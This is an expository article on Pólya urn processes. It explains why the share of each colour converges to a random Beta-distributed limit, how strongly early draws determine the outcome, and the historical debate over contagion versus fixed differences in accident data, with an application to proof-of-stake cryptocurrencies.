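# Pólya urns and reinforcement: how early draws shape the outcome and when it locks in

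## Urn processes and the questions they answer

A Pólya urn is a random process in which whatever has happened becomes more likely to happen again. Any rule with this effect is a form of reinforcement, and the Pólya urn is about the simplest example. An urn holds balls of two or more colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a fixed number of extra balls of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the urn in the 1920s as a model of contagion. Researchers have since applied it, or close relatives of it, to industrial accidents, competing technologies, growing nerve cells and the links of the internet.

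Urn processes are studied mostly to learn how chance early draws affect the long-run mix of colours. Suppose the first few draws favour red. Red's advantage might disappear as the draws continue, persist as a permanently larger fraction of the urn, or grow until almost all the balls are red. All three outcomes can happen in urns whose rules look similar.

### Contents, draw, replacement rule, share

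*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) treats the urn as the basic building block of the subject. Specifying an urn process means stating how many balls of each colour the urn holds at the start, how a ball is drawn, and what goes back into the urn after each draw (the replacement rule). In the Pólya urn, every ball is equally likely to be drawn, and the replacement rule adds balls of the drawn colour only. Other urns change the draw, the replacement rule, or both. For instance, the draw may favour the majority colour by more than its share of the balls, or the replacement rule may also add a few balls of the other colour.

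A colour's share is the fraction of balls in the urn that are that colour. With R red and B black balls, red's share is R/(R + B). In a Pólya urn, this is also the chance that the next ball drawn is red, so the share is the quantity to follow.

Janson (2019), in *Rate of convergence for traditional Pólya urns*, points out that the amount of each colour can be any positive number, not just a whole number of balls, since the rule needs only the proportions. The chances depend on the size of the addition relative to the starting contents, so multiplying both by the same factor changes nothing. An urn that starts with ten red and ten black balls and gains ten at each draw has the same chances as one that starts with one of each and gains one.

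### A short run by hand

An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same color. Red and black are equally likely on the first draw. If it gives red, the urn holds two red and one black, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. If the second draw then gives black, the urn holds two of each and the chance returns to 1/2. If the third and fourth draws both give red, the urn holds four red and two black, and red's share is 2/3 again.

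The same four results would have had different effects under the two schemes that most textbooks teach first. In drawing with replacement, the ball goes back into the urn and no extra ball is added. In drawing without replacement, the ball stays out and the urn needs more balls at the start, so the last column of the table begins with five red and five black.

| Results so far | Chance of red next: Pólya urn | Plain replacement | Without replacement |
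|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| red | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| red, black | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| red, black, red | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| red, black, red, red | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A single number, Δ, covers all three columns. Vacek's *Sur la loi de Polya régissant les faits corrélatifs* (1932), an early exposition of Pólya's idea, gives the rule as putting back 1 + Δ balls of the drawn colour. Setting Δ = 0 gives plain replacement, Δ = −1 gives drawing without replacement, and any positive Δ gives reinforcement. Pólya (1930), reprinted in IREM de Lyon's *Les urnes de Pòlya* (2020), described success and failure as both "contagious" when Δ is positive, and wrote that when Δ is negative each draw tends to bring a reversal of fortune.

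The table also shows the steps getting smaller. The first draw moved red's share by 1/6 and the fourth by only 1/15. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, no single draw can move the share by as much as a thousandth. Early draws can move the share more than later ones simply because the urn holds fewer balls when they happen.

We can learn little from one run about how much runs vary. After two draws from the one-and-one urn, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is the same, and so is the chance of one of each. A fair coin would give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. After any number of draws from the urn, every possible count of reds is equally likely. After a hundred draws, the Pólya urn has therefore produced between 40 and 60 reds in only about 21% of runs, compared with about 96% for plain replacement. (Drawing without replacement from fifty of each would always give exactly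 fifty reds, because the urn would be empty by then.) A long run with plain replacement almost always gives a fraction of reds near one half, but with reinforcement the fraction can end up anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Accidents, contagion and several rediscoveries

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov studied the urn before Pólya did. Janson dates this work to 1917, while *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury's history of how often scientists have rediscovered this family of models, dates it to 1907. Markov wanted to know what happens to the law of large numbers, the theorem behind the 96% above, when the trials depend on one another.

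The practical problem arose from counts of accidents among munitions workers, which Greenwood and Yule (1920) analysed in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. One set covered 648 women who had worked on six-inch shells for five weeks. If every woman had run the same constant risk, regardless of any earlier accidents, the counts should have followed the Poisson distribution, the standard law for rare independent events. Instead, more women than expected had no accident (447 rather than 406) or three accidents (21 rather than 7), and fewer had one (132 rather than 189).

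Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations for this. An accident might change the later risk of the person who had it, or the women might have differed in their liability from the start. They worked out the equations for both, but those for the first were too cumbersome for everyday use. For the second, they used a convenient skewed curve for the spread of liabilities and got a simple formula with two constants. Its values for the three numbers were 442, 140 and 14, which fitted the data well without assuming any reinforcement.

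They had also tried a scheme closer to an urn, in which balls fell into pigeon-holes and a hole that caught one ball became more likely to catch the next. They dropped it as a theory of accidents because raising one hole's chance of catching the next ball lowers the chances of the others, whereas a worker's injury does not make her workmates safer. For the same reason, the colours of an urn suit rivals for a fixed total, such as technologies competing for the next buyer, or the alternative outcomes of a single trial.

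Pólya and his co-author F. Eggenberger took the second option in 1923. Vacek tells the background: the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz had shown that the Poisson law fails for contagious diseases, where one case brings on others, but had replaced it with a scheme too artificial to calculate with. In the urn, let red stand for a case of the disease and black for no case. Make red rare, with an initial share of h/n in a run of n draws, and let each draw add balls amounting to d/n of the original contents. As n grows, the chance of exactly k cases tends to

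P(k) = (1 + d)^(−h/d) × h(h + d)(h + 2d)…(h + (k − 1)d) / (k! (1 + d)^k).

Here h is the average number of cases and d measures the strength of the contagion. As d approaches zero, the distribution approaches the Poisson. The formula is the same as Greenwood and Yule's, with their two constants set to h/d and 1/d. Contagion among identical people therefore leads to the same distribution of counts as fixed differences between people who do not affect one another, and we cannot tell from the counts alone which of the two produced them. Most work on accidents has assumed fixed differences. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, write that it has been customary since 1920 to assume that each person has a constant accident rate and that these rates vary from person to person.

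The mechanism has appeared under several names. Simkin and Roychowdhury trace the names of a close relative, in which a ball of a new colour sometimes enters the urn. Derek Price called it "cumulative advantage" in 1976, in work on citations of scientific papers, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert called it "preferential attachment" in 1999, in work on networks. Pemantle adds "lock-in", chiefly from economics, and "self-organization", from physics and the study of automata. According to Pemantle, these fields kept rediscovering the same property of the urn, its random limit, which people outside probability theory often find hard to grasp.

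### Some notions from probability

A random limit is a long-run value that exists in every run but differs from run to run. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. If you draw one without looking and toss it forever, the fraction of heads settles at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the coin. The share of one color in a Pólya urn also settles at a random limit, but there is no initial pick, and the limit can be any value between 0 and 1.

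The proportion of red balls will settle down almost surely, which means with probability 1. Exceptions are conceivable, but together they have probability zero. An endless run of reds from the one-and-one urn is likewise conceivable but has probability zero. The chance that the first n draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to n/(n + 1), which comes to 1/(n + 1) and shrinks to zero as n grows. Black therefore appears almost surely at some point, but it may take a long time. The chance that the first 99 draws are all red is 1%, whereas the chance that a fair coin lands heads seven times in a row is only about 0.8%.

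The conditional expectation of a quantity is its average next value, given everything that has happened so far. With two red balls and one black in the urn, red's share will move to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so its conditional expectation is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

That equals red's current share, and the two would match whatever numbers of balls we started with. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The share of each colour in a Pólya urn is therefore a martingale. When red is ahead, it will probably gain more balls than black, but only in proportion to what it has, so on average its share does not grow, which the phrase "the rich get richer" can obscure. The share would not be a martingale if each draw added a ball of the *other* colour. From two red and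 one black, the expected next share of red would then be 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 7/12, which is less than 2/3, so the leading colour's share would fall on average.

### Three meanings of lock-in

"Lock-in" suggests an outcome that later events no longer overturn, but people use the word for at least three different outcomes. A colour's share may converge to some value, the colour in front may stay in front, or one colour may get every later draw.

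Pemantle describes a model of nerve growth by Konstantin and Raya Khanin, who wanted to know how one of several seemingly identical outgrowths elongates while the others stay short. In their model, one outgrowth grows by a fixed length at each step, and each one's chance of growing is proportional to its current length raised to some power α. The same rule can be applied to an urn by replacing lengths with numbers of balls. Suppose the urn holds twenty red balls and ten black. With α = 0, the numbers don't matter, and the next ball is red with chance 1/2. With α = 1, the chance is 2/3, as in the Pólya urn. With α = 2, it is 400/500, or 4/5.

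When α = 0, a fair coin toss determines whether each new ball is red. Red's share almost surely locks in, converging to one half, but the lead keeps changing forever. A gap of a few dozen balls barely affects the share in an urn of millions, and a run of luck can always close it.

In the Pólya urn, where α = 1, each colour's share settles at a random value, almost surely different from one half, and from some draw onwards the same colour is always ahead. The trailing colour never drops out, however. If its share settles at 15%, it will continue to make up about 15% of the draws indefinitely.

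The third kind of lock-in appears only when α is greater than 1. After some random time, only one outgrowth keeps growing, and in the urn every draw is the same colour. Exponents between 1/2 and 1 show how much the meanings of lock-in can differ. The ratio of the lengths approaches 1 while the absolute difference between them keeps increasing, so one outgrowth can stay ahead permanently even though its lead shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the total length.

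Economists use "lock-in" for outcomes that these distinctions separate. Pemantle recounts two market stories under that heading. In one, buyers follow existing sales in proportion, and the rivals end up with stable random market shares. In the other, buyers follow existing sales more than proportionally, and a single product ends up with the market. A firm with a settled 15% of the market is in a very different position from a firm that gets no more customers, and an argument that holds for one need not hold for the other.

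The kind of lock-in depends on the rule, and small changes to the rule can matter more than large changes to the starting contents. For the Pólya urn, why does the share settle, and how much do the first ten or hundred draws determine its final value? What happens if the draw favours the majority colour, if each draw also adds a ball or two of the other colour, or if several urns influence one another? In a market or a bestseller list, we can't observe the rule directly, so a leading product may owe its place to a lucky start or may have been better from the beginning. Greenwood and Yule's study of shell-workers faced the same difficulty.

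## The Pólya urn: why the share settles at a random value

After n draws from a Pólya urn, a single draw can shift the share by roughly 1/n. These shrinking steps alone don't guarantee that the share settles. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the steps could in principle carry the share back and forth forever. Two standard proofs show that the share does settle. One treats the share as a fair game. The other starts from the probability of a particular sequence of draws and also gives the exact distribution of the limit.

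### The order of the draws drops out

Suppose an urn starts with two red and three black balls and gains one ball of the drawn colour after each draw. The chance of drawing red, red, black is 2/5 × 3/6 × 3/7, and the chance of black, red, red is 3/5 × 2/6 × 3/7. Both equal 3/35, as does the chance of red, black, red. The denominators are always 5, 6 and 7 because the urn grows by one ball whichever colour is drawn. The numerators are always 2 for the first red draw, 3 for the second and 3 for the black draw, so changing the order of the draws rearranges the numerators without changing their product.

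The same holds for any starting contents. If the urn starts with a red and b black balls, a particular sequence of n draws containing k reds has probability

P = [a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1) × b(b + 1)…(b + n − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)].

The formula contains the number of reds but not their positions, so reordering a sequence of draws doesn't change its probability. Probabilists call such draws exchangeable. Independent coin tosses are also exchangeable, but the urn's draws are not independent, because a red draw makes later reds more likely.

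Because the draws are exchangeable, the hundredth draw has the same chance of being red as the first, a/(a + b), before anyone has drawn a ball. In the urn that starts with one ball of each colour, a red first draw raises the chance of red on the hundredth from 1/2 to 2/3. Since the two positions can be swapped, someone who learns only that the hundredth draw was red should also give the first draw a 2/3 chance of having been red, even though the hundredth draw had no effect on the first.

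For the one-and-one urn, the formula reduces to k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to order k reds among n draws, and multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n, so every count of reds is equally likely. With three draws, for example, red-red-red has probability 1/4, while each of the three orders of two reds and a black has probability 1/12. With a fair coin, every order has probability 1/8, so mixed results are more likely only because more orders produce them. In the urn, each lopsided order is more likely than each mixed one, by exactly enough to make up for there being fewer of them.

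### The share as a fair game

The share is a martingale in any Pólya urn, not just in the one with two red balls and one black. With R red balls among N and one ball added per draw, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(R/N) × (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) × R/(N + 1) = R/N,

the same as before the draw. The share also stays between 0 and 1. A theorem of the American mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that a martingale with bounds like these converges almost surely.

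Doob's theorem rests on the idea that nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. Suppose an asset's price always equals the share of red. A trader buys one unit whenever the price falls below 0.4, sells it when the price rises above 0.6, and then repeats. Each completed round earns at least 0.2, and the most the trader can lose on a unit still in hand is the 0.4 paid for it. Since every trade is at a fair price, the expected profit is zero, so the average number of completed rounds is at most two. If the share had any chance of swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, that average would be infinite. The same reasoning rules out endless swings between any other two levels, however close together, so the share has to converge.

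Because the share is a martingale, its expected value stays at its starting value, so the limits average a/(a + b) over many runs. But they cannot all equal that value, because the successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up, and the spread between runs can only grow. After one draw from the one-and-one urn, the share is already 1/3 in half of all runs and 2/3 in the other half.

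This proof works even when the order of the draws affects a sequence's probability. Suppose the first draw adds one ball and the second adds ten. The share is still a martingale and still converges, but starting from one ball of each colour, red-red-black has probability 1/39 and black-red-red has probability 11/78, more than five times as much. Pemantle calls the analysis by exchangeability the prettiest one for the Pólya urn, but also "neither robust nor widely applicable", and attributes the exchangeability of the draws to luck.

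### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two outcomes has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random. Fernández and Fernández (2021) give the full statement in *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn*. There is exactly one distribution for the bias θ such that the probability of any sequence with k reds in n draws equals the average of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). The fraction of reds converges almost surely, and its limit has that distribution. Among runs whose limit is θ, the draws are independent, and each is red with probability θ.

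To see why, take the first N draws, with N very large, and suppose K of them are red. Since the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability, every arrangement of the K reds is equally likely, as in a well-shuffled pack of N cards. The first ten draws are then like ten cards dealt from the top. When the pack has a million cards, dealing ten barely changes the proportion of reds left, so the ten cards behave almost exactly like independent tosses with chance K/N of red. The approximation becomes exact as N grows.

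The sequence has to be infinite. If a pack of one red and one black card is shuffled and both cards are dealt, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the deal is exchangeable. But tossing a randomly chosen coin twice cannot reproduce it, because any coin can land the same way both times, and the deal never gives two reds or two blacks.

The urn never runs out, so the theorem gives a second proof that the share of red converges. After n draws with k reds, the share is (a + k)/(a + b + n). As n grows, the starting balls matter less, so the share has the same limit as the fraction of red draws, k/n.

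### The distribution of the limit

To find the distribution of θ, Fernández and Fernández rewrite the sequence formula as an average over coins. It equals the average of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) when θ has the density

f(θ) = C θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1), with C = Γ(a + b)/(Γ(a)Γ(b)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions; for a whole number a, Γ(a) is (a − 1)!. This is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Under de Finetti's theorem, each exchangeable sequence has only one such distribution, so the urn's limiting share must follow Beta(a, b). When a = b = 1, the density is flat, so the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. With two red balls and one black, the density rises in a straight line, f(θ) = 2θ, and red ends up with more than half the urn in three runs out of four.

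The variance of the limit is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). If we start with more balls in the same proportions, the variance shrinks and the limits cluster around the starting share. Adding more balls per draw has the opposite effect. Dividing every amount by Δ leaves the chances unchanged, so if we add Δ balls of the drawn colour after each draw, the limit has a Beta(a/Δ, b/Δ) distribution. *A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) uses this result to model the spread of infection.

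| Starting red and black | Balls added per draw | Limit | Runs in which red settles between 40% and 60% | Runs in which one colour settles above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | Beta(100, 100) | over 99% | practically none |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | Beta(10, 10) | 63% | under 0.001% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | Beta(1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 4% | 81% |

The first two distributions peak at one half. The last is U-shaped, because the first draw leaves the urn with eleven balls of one colour and one of the other. In about 64% of such runs, one colour settles at less than 1% of the urn. But however many balls each draw adds, the share converges to exactly 0 or 1 with probability zero, so the rare colour keeps being drawn.

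With more than two colours, the limit is a whole set of shares that add up to 1. Pemantle credits David Blackwell and James MacQueen with showing in 1973 that it follows the Dirichlet distribution. For d colours with starting numbers a₁, …, a_d, the density at the shares x₁, …, x_d is proportional to

x₁^(a₁ − 1) × x₂^(a₂ − 1) × … × x_d^(a_d − 1).

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division of the urn is equally likely. We can follow a single colour by treating all the others as one, which leaves an ordinary two-colour urn. In a three-colour urn with one ball of each, red's limiting share is therefore Beta(1, 2). It averages 1/3 and exceeds one half in a quarter of runs. The other two colours have the same chance, and no two colours can both exceed one half, so some colour ends up with a majority in three quarters of runs.

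### A coin picked beforehand

There are two ways to generate the same random strings of reds and blacks. One is to draw from a Pólya urn that starts with a ball of each colour. The other is to pick a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then repeatedly toss a coin that lands red with probability θ. By de Finetti's theorem, any given string is equally likely under both methods. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of a broader family of urns, presents the second method as independent choices averaged over a single propensity drawn at the start.

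The urn and the coin give the same probabilities for different reasons. If the first result is red, the chance that the second is red is 2/3 in both. The urn now holds two red balls and one black. The coin is unchanged, but a red toss is evidence that it favours red. The average of θ² is 1/3 and the average of θ is 1/2, so the chance of a second red after a first is 1/3 divided by 1/2. After k reds in n draws, both calculations give (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of another red. Pemantle describes the correspondence in Bayesian terms. The urn's starting contents represent an initial opinion about the coin, and its contents after n draws represent that opinion revised after the tosses.

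Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same arithmetic in what Pemantle calls a tongue-in-cheek estimate of whether the sun would rise tomorrow. From some 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, or about 1.8 million days, he put the odds at roughly 1.8 million to one in favour. These are the odds for an urn that gains a ball with every sunrise, although the calculation does not require one sunrise to help cause the next.

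A single run, however long, doesn't reveal the reinforcement. Suppose an urn's share settles at 0.73. Among all runs with that limit, the draws are independent from the first one on, each with a 73% chance of red. A statistician who received a million draws from one such run, without knowing how they were generated, would conclude that they came from an ordinary biased coin. Only a comparison of several runs shows that the limit is random. Such a process is called non-ergodic, meaning that the average along one run, however long, differs from the average over all runs.

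In the urn, the early draws cause the outcome. If the first draw had been black, the urn would have held different balls, and every later draw would have had a different chance of being red. With the coin, the early tosses only reveal the outcome, because the long-run fraction would have been the same if the first toss had gone the other way. Both accounts give every sequence the same probability, so we can't tell which is right from the probabilities alone. We need to know something about how the machine works.

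The draws themselves produce the limiting share, and the early draws influence it most. Before the first draw, nothing in an urn with one red and one black ball corresponds to a limit such as 0.73. De Finetti's theorem proves that the draws can be described as tosses of a coin with bias θ, but θ is defined as the limit of the whole infinite sequence, so the theorem does not imply that the urn had a hidden bias from the start.

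### True contagion and fixed differences

The two machines correspond to the two explanations that Greenwood and Yule considered for the shell-workers' accidents. The accident counts could not distinguish between them, but the dates might, because if accidents are contagious, a worker's risk should jump after each one.

William Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, described a version of the Pólya urn that runs in continuous time, which lets us check. Measure time so that the average worker has one accident per unit, and let d again be the strength of the contagion. A worker who has had k accidents by time t then has accidents at the rate

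(1 + kd)/(1 + td).

The rate jumps with each accident and falls between accidents. With d = 1, a worker with no accidents by time 1 has a rate of 1/2, and one with three accidents has a rate of 2.

Now suppose instead that each worker has a constant liability, spread over the workforce according to Greenwood and Yule's curve. Workers with three accidents by time 1 have an average liability of 2, and those with none have an average of 1/2. The formula is the same for every k and t, but here it gives the risk an observer should expect for a worker with a given record, while the worker's own risk never changes. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the dates of the accidents any more than from the counts. *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models* (1977) relates this to de Finetti's theorem. Under fairly mild conditions, each person's events will look like those of a Poisson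 process with its own rate, and the Pólya process for accidents is one such case.

Feller objected to inferring real contagion whenever Pólya's distribution fits the data well, and credited O. Lundberg with pointing out that this inference is unjustified. In football, for example, the numbers of goals in individual games follow a clearly "contagious" distribution, which could mean that a goal makes further goals more likely or that some teams are better than others. Feller thought a mixture of the two would be closest to the truth in most cases, and Greenwood and Yule had also expected both factors to operate. Feller also wrote that none of the distributions then in use seemed to permit the conclusion that a phenomenon was contagious. This claim concerns what one can infer from the fit of a distribution, so other evidence might still decide the matter.

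Contagion can also take forms other than a Pólya urn. In one of Greenwood and Yule's versions, a worker's risk changes permanently after the first accident, and later accidents don't change it again. They fitted this model to 750 people in a shop making shrapnel shells. In the best fit, the risk fell after the first accident, from 0.60 to 0.50 accidents over the period, as if people had become more careful. The model predicted that 260 people would have exactly one accident, but the records showed 294, and Greenwood and Yule did not think the fit was good. A poor fit here is evidence against only this form of contagion.

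### Interventions and observations that separate them

The most direct way to tell the urn from the coin is to force an outcome. Adding a red ball to the one-and-one urn without drawing raises both the chance of red on the next draw and the average long-run share of red to 2/3. Writing "red" in the coin's record without tossing it leaves the chance of red on the next toss at 1/2. After ten forced reds, the chance of red is 11/12 for the urn and 1/2 for the coin. If the ten reds had come up by chance, it would be 11/12 for both.

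*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works out what an intervention means for exchangeable data, assuming that a hidden parameter (here the coin's bias) generates the observations. In its two-variable example, setting one observation of the first variable to a chosen value does not change the probabilities of that variable's other observations, although seeing that value would. This is correct for the coin, but for an urn with physical balls we have to apply the replacement rule to the forced ball instead. We cannot tell which method to use from probabilities estimated from undisturbed draws.

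Researchers can give randomly chosen products some early sales or votes that they did not earn, which is much easier than assigning accidents to workers at random. If later buyers respond, the early sales had an effect of their own, because the chosen products were no better on average than the rest. Researchers can also rerun the process from the same start. An urn refilled with its original contents will settle at a new fraction, whereas a coin tossed again will settle at the same one as before.

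Without an intervention, we can still look for sequences in which order matters. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the *square* of its number of balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, red-red-black has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, and black-red-red has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. Given enough runs, an observer could detect the difference and rule out any coin with a fixed bias. This would not establish reinforcement, because order can also matter when a coin's bias drifts over time, much as a football team's chance of winning changes when it tires or loses its best player.

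Contagion that wears off is easier to detect, because events cluster soon after one another. *Assessing transient carryover effects in recurrent event processes* (2013) studies models in which an event multiplies a person's risk by some factor for a limited time, after which the risk returns to its usual level. It also shows that pooling people with different constant risks can make it look as though each event raises the chance of the next, because high-risk people have many events close together. A test has to allow for these differences, for instance by comparing each person's risk just after an event with the same person's risk at other times.

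The overall accident rate can also help distinguish these explanations. In the Pólya process, workers' risk rises after accidents and falls in quiet periods, and these changes balance out, so the average risk across the workforce stays level. If accidents raised the risk and nothing lowered it, the average would climb as more workers had their first accident. With fixed differences between workers, the rate would also stay level as long as the work stayed the same. But faster production also increases accidents, so this test needs a good record of working conditions.

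Finally, we can try to measure differences between the workers before any accidents happen. If a test of eyesight or reaction time on the first day predicts who will have many accidents, at least some of the variation was there from the start. With identical urns, nothing measured before the first draw would predict the final shares. A test that predicts nothing is weaker evidence that the workers started out alike, since they may have differed in some way it did not measure.

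## How much the early draws decide

After a few draws, an urn's contents already give some clue to the final share of each colour. After n draws, the urn behaves exactly like a new urn that starts with its current contents. If it holds R red and B black balls, red's final share therefore follows the Beta(R, B) distribution. From this we can calculate how much of the uncertainty about the final share disappears in the first n draws, and how often the colour that leads early also leads in the end.

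### The variance that each draw settles

Suppose the urn holds N balls, red's share is x, and each draw adds one ball. The next draw raises the share by (1 − x)/(N + 1) with probability x, or lowers it by x/(N + 1) with probability 1 − x. The variance of this step is x(1 − x)/(N + 1)². The final share has a beta distribution with variance x(1 − x)/(N + 1). The next draw therefore accounts for 1/(N + 1) of the variance in the final share, whatever x is, and on average N/(N + 1) of that variance remains after the draw.

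An urn that starts with a red and b black balls begins with N = a + b, and N rises by one at each draw. After n draws, the fraction of the original variance still open is on average

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) × (a + b + 1)/(a + b + 2) × … × (a + b + n − 1)/(a + b + n) = (a + b)/(a + b + n),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The n draws have settled the rest, n/(n + a + b).

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw accounts for a third of the variance in the final colour proportions, the first ten draws for 83% and the first hundred for 98%. If it starts with 100 of each, the first draw accounts for only 1/201 of the variance, and it takes a thousand draws to reach 83%. It takes as many draws as there were balls at the start to account for half the variance.

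These fractions are averages over runs. In the one-and-one urn, the remaining variance in the long-run share of red is 7% of the original after ten reds in a row, but 23% after five reds and five blacks.

In an ordinary urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of red on any later draw is 2/3 if the first draw was red and 1/3 if it was black. This gap of 1/3 never shrinks, and it equals the fraction of variance that the first draw settles. In general, both are 1/(a + b + 1). *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviours of autocorrelation function* (2021) uses the long-run value of this gap to study urns in which the weight of a draw depends on its age. If the gap shrinks to zero in such an urn, the first draw has no lasting effect.

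### Which colour ends ahead

Wallstrom (2011) explains in *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* that the chance of ending ahead can be calculated from fair coin tosses. If the urn holds R red and B black balls, the probability that black ends ahead equals the probability of getting at most B − 1 heads in R + B − 1 tosses. This is because, if R + B − 1 points are placed at random between 0 and 1, the Rth point from the left has a Beta(R, B) distribution, just like red's final share. That point lies below one half when at least R points land in the left half, which leaves at most B − 1 in the right half. Each point is equally likely to land in either half, so the number in the right half has the same distribution as the number of heads.

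If the first draw from an urn with one red and one black ball is red, the probability that black ends in the majority equals the probability of getting no heads in two fair coin tosses, which is 1/4. The colour drawn first therefore ends in the majority with probability 3/4, matching the earlier result from the beta density.

If an urn starts with 100 red and 100 black balls and the first draw is red, the probability that black ends ahead equals the probability of at most 99 heads in 200 fair coin tosses. Exactly 100 heads has a probability of about 5.6%, and fewer than 100 is as likely as more than 100, so black ends ahead with a probability of about 47.2%. The colour drawn first therefore ends ahead with a probability of about 53%.

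Suppose that ten draws from the one-and-one urn have given eight reds. The urn now holds nine red balls and three black, so red's limiting share has a Beta(9, 3) distribution. The probability that black ends ahead equals the probability of at most two heads in eleven fair coin tosses, which is (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048, or about 0.03. Red therefore ends ahead with probability of about 0.97, but the size of its lead is much less certain. Its final share averages 75%, and the middle 90% of runs range from 53% to 92%. If the urn had started with 100 balls of each color, eight reds in ten draws would give red only a 66% chance of ending ahead.

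The trailing colour may also catch up and then fall behind again. It must catch up before it can end ahead, and once the urn is level, each colour has an even chance of ending ahead. The chance that the trailing colour ever catches up is therefore twice the chance that it ends ahead. After the first draw from the one-and-one urn, the chance of catching up is 1/2, so in half of all runs the colour drawn first always stays ahead. With plain replacement, by contrast, the numbers of red and black results are certain to become equal again.

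Antal, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2010), in *First Passage Properties of the Pólya Urn Process*, show that if the trailing colour catches up, it usually does so early. Starting from two red balls and one black, the chance that the colours have been tied at least once by the time the urn holds 2n balls is (n − 1)/(2n − 1). This chance is 9/19 at twenty balls and approaches 1/2 as the urn grows. If red has always led by the time the urn holds twenty balls, black has a 1 in 20 chance of ever catching up. If red has always led by a hundred balls, the chance is 1 in 100.

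In a large urn, a lead is hard to overturn once it is well above the square root of the number of balls. In an urn of 10,000 balls, a colour with a lead of 100 (5,050 against 4,950) has an 84% chance of ending ahead. A colour with 51.5% of the balls, a lead of 300, has a 99.9% chance, though its final majority would be slim.

The colour in front always has some chance of never losing its lead, however small that lead is. Janson (2025), in *A note on Pólya urns*, proves this for any fixed number of added balls, and for more than two colours, by changing the order of the draws. In some runs, the colour that led at the start is ahead from some draw onwards. Janson rearranges the draws before that point so that the leader's come first. Its lead then rises before falling to the same positive value it had at that point in the original order, so it never reaches zero. The rearranged run also has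 a positive chance of happening.

### Starting size and the size of the addition

The same formulas apply to an urn that gains Δ balls at each draw if we divide every amount by Δ. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) describes such an urn by its starting share and the ratio δ = Δ/(a + b). The first n draws then settle a fraction nδ/(1 + nδ) of the variance.

| Starting red and black | Balls added per draw | Variance settled by the first draw | Variance settled by ten draws | Chance that the colour drawn first ends ahead |
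|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 53% |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 5% | 33% | 59% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 33% | 83% | 75% |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 83% | 98% | 94% |

Cryptocurrencies that use a scheme called proof of stake work much like a Pólya urn. A random draw picks who adds the next block of transactions to the shared record. Each holder's chance equals their share of the coins, and the winner receives new coins. Bitcoin doesn't use this scheme, but Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, ask what would have happened if it had. Bitcoin started with 50 coins and paid 50 more for each block, so the first draw would have doubled the number of coins and settled half the variance in a holder's long-run share. For someone who began with a third of the coins, that share would have followed a Beta(1/3, 2/3) distribution, with a high probability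 of ending up with nearly everything or nearly nothing. If the draws had started with 50,000 coins, the first would have settled only 1/1,001 of the variance.

In a large pool, holders who start with more coins have steadier shares. *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (Tang, 2022) compares each holder's final share with their starting share. In a very large pool, someone who starts with one reward's worth of coins has about a 14% chance that their share will at least double, and a 39% chance that it will fall by half or more. For someone who starts with 10,000 rewards' worth, Tang's bound gives at least a 98.75% chance that the share at any given later time is within a tenth of its starting value. This holds even if those 10,000 rewards are a tiny fraction of the pool. The calculation assumes that no one trades coins. Trading could make the shares more or less stable.

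### Why no single draw is decisive

After the first draw from the one-and-one urn, the colour not drawn still has a one-in-four chance of ending ahead, and each later draw has less effect. When an urn holds N balls, drawing red instead of black makes red's share 1/(N + 1) higher after the new ball is added. Because the share is a martingale, red's average final share is higher by the same amount. Forcing the first draw to be red instead of black therefore raises red's average final share by 1/3. Forcing the hundredth draw, when the urn holds 101 balls, raises it by 1/102.

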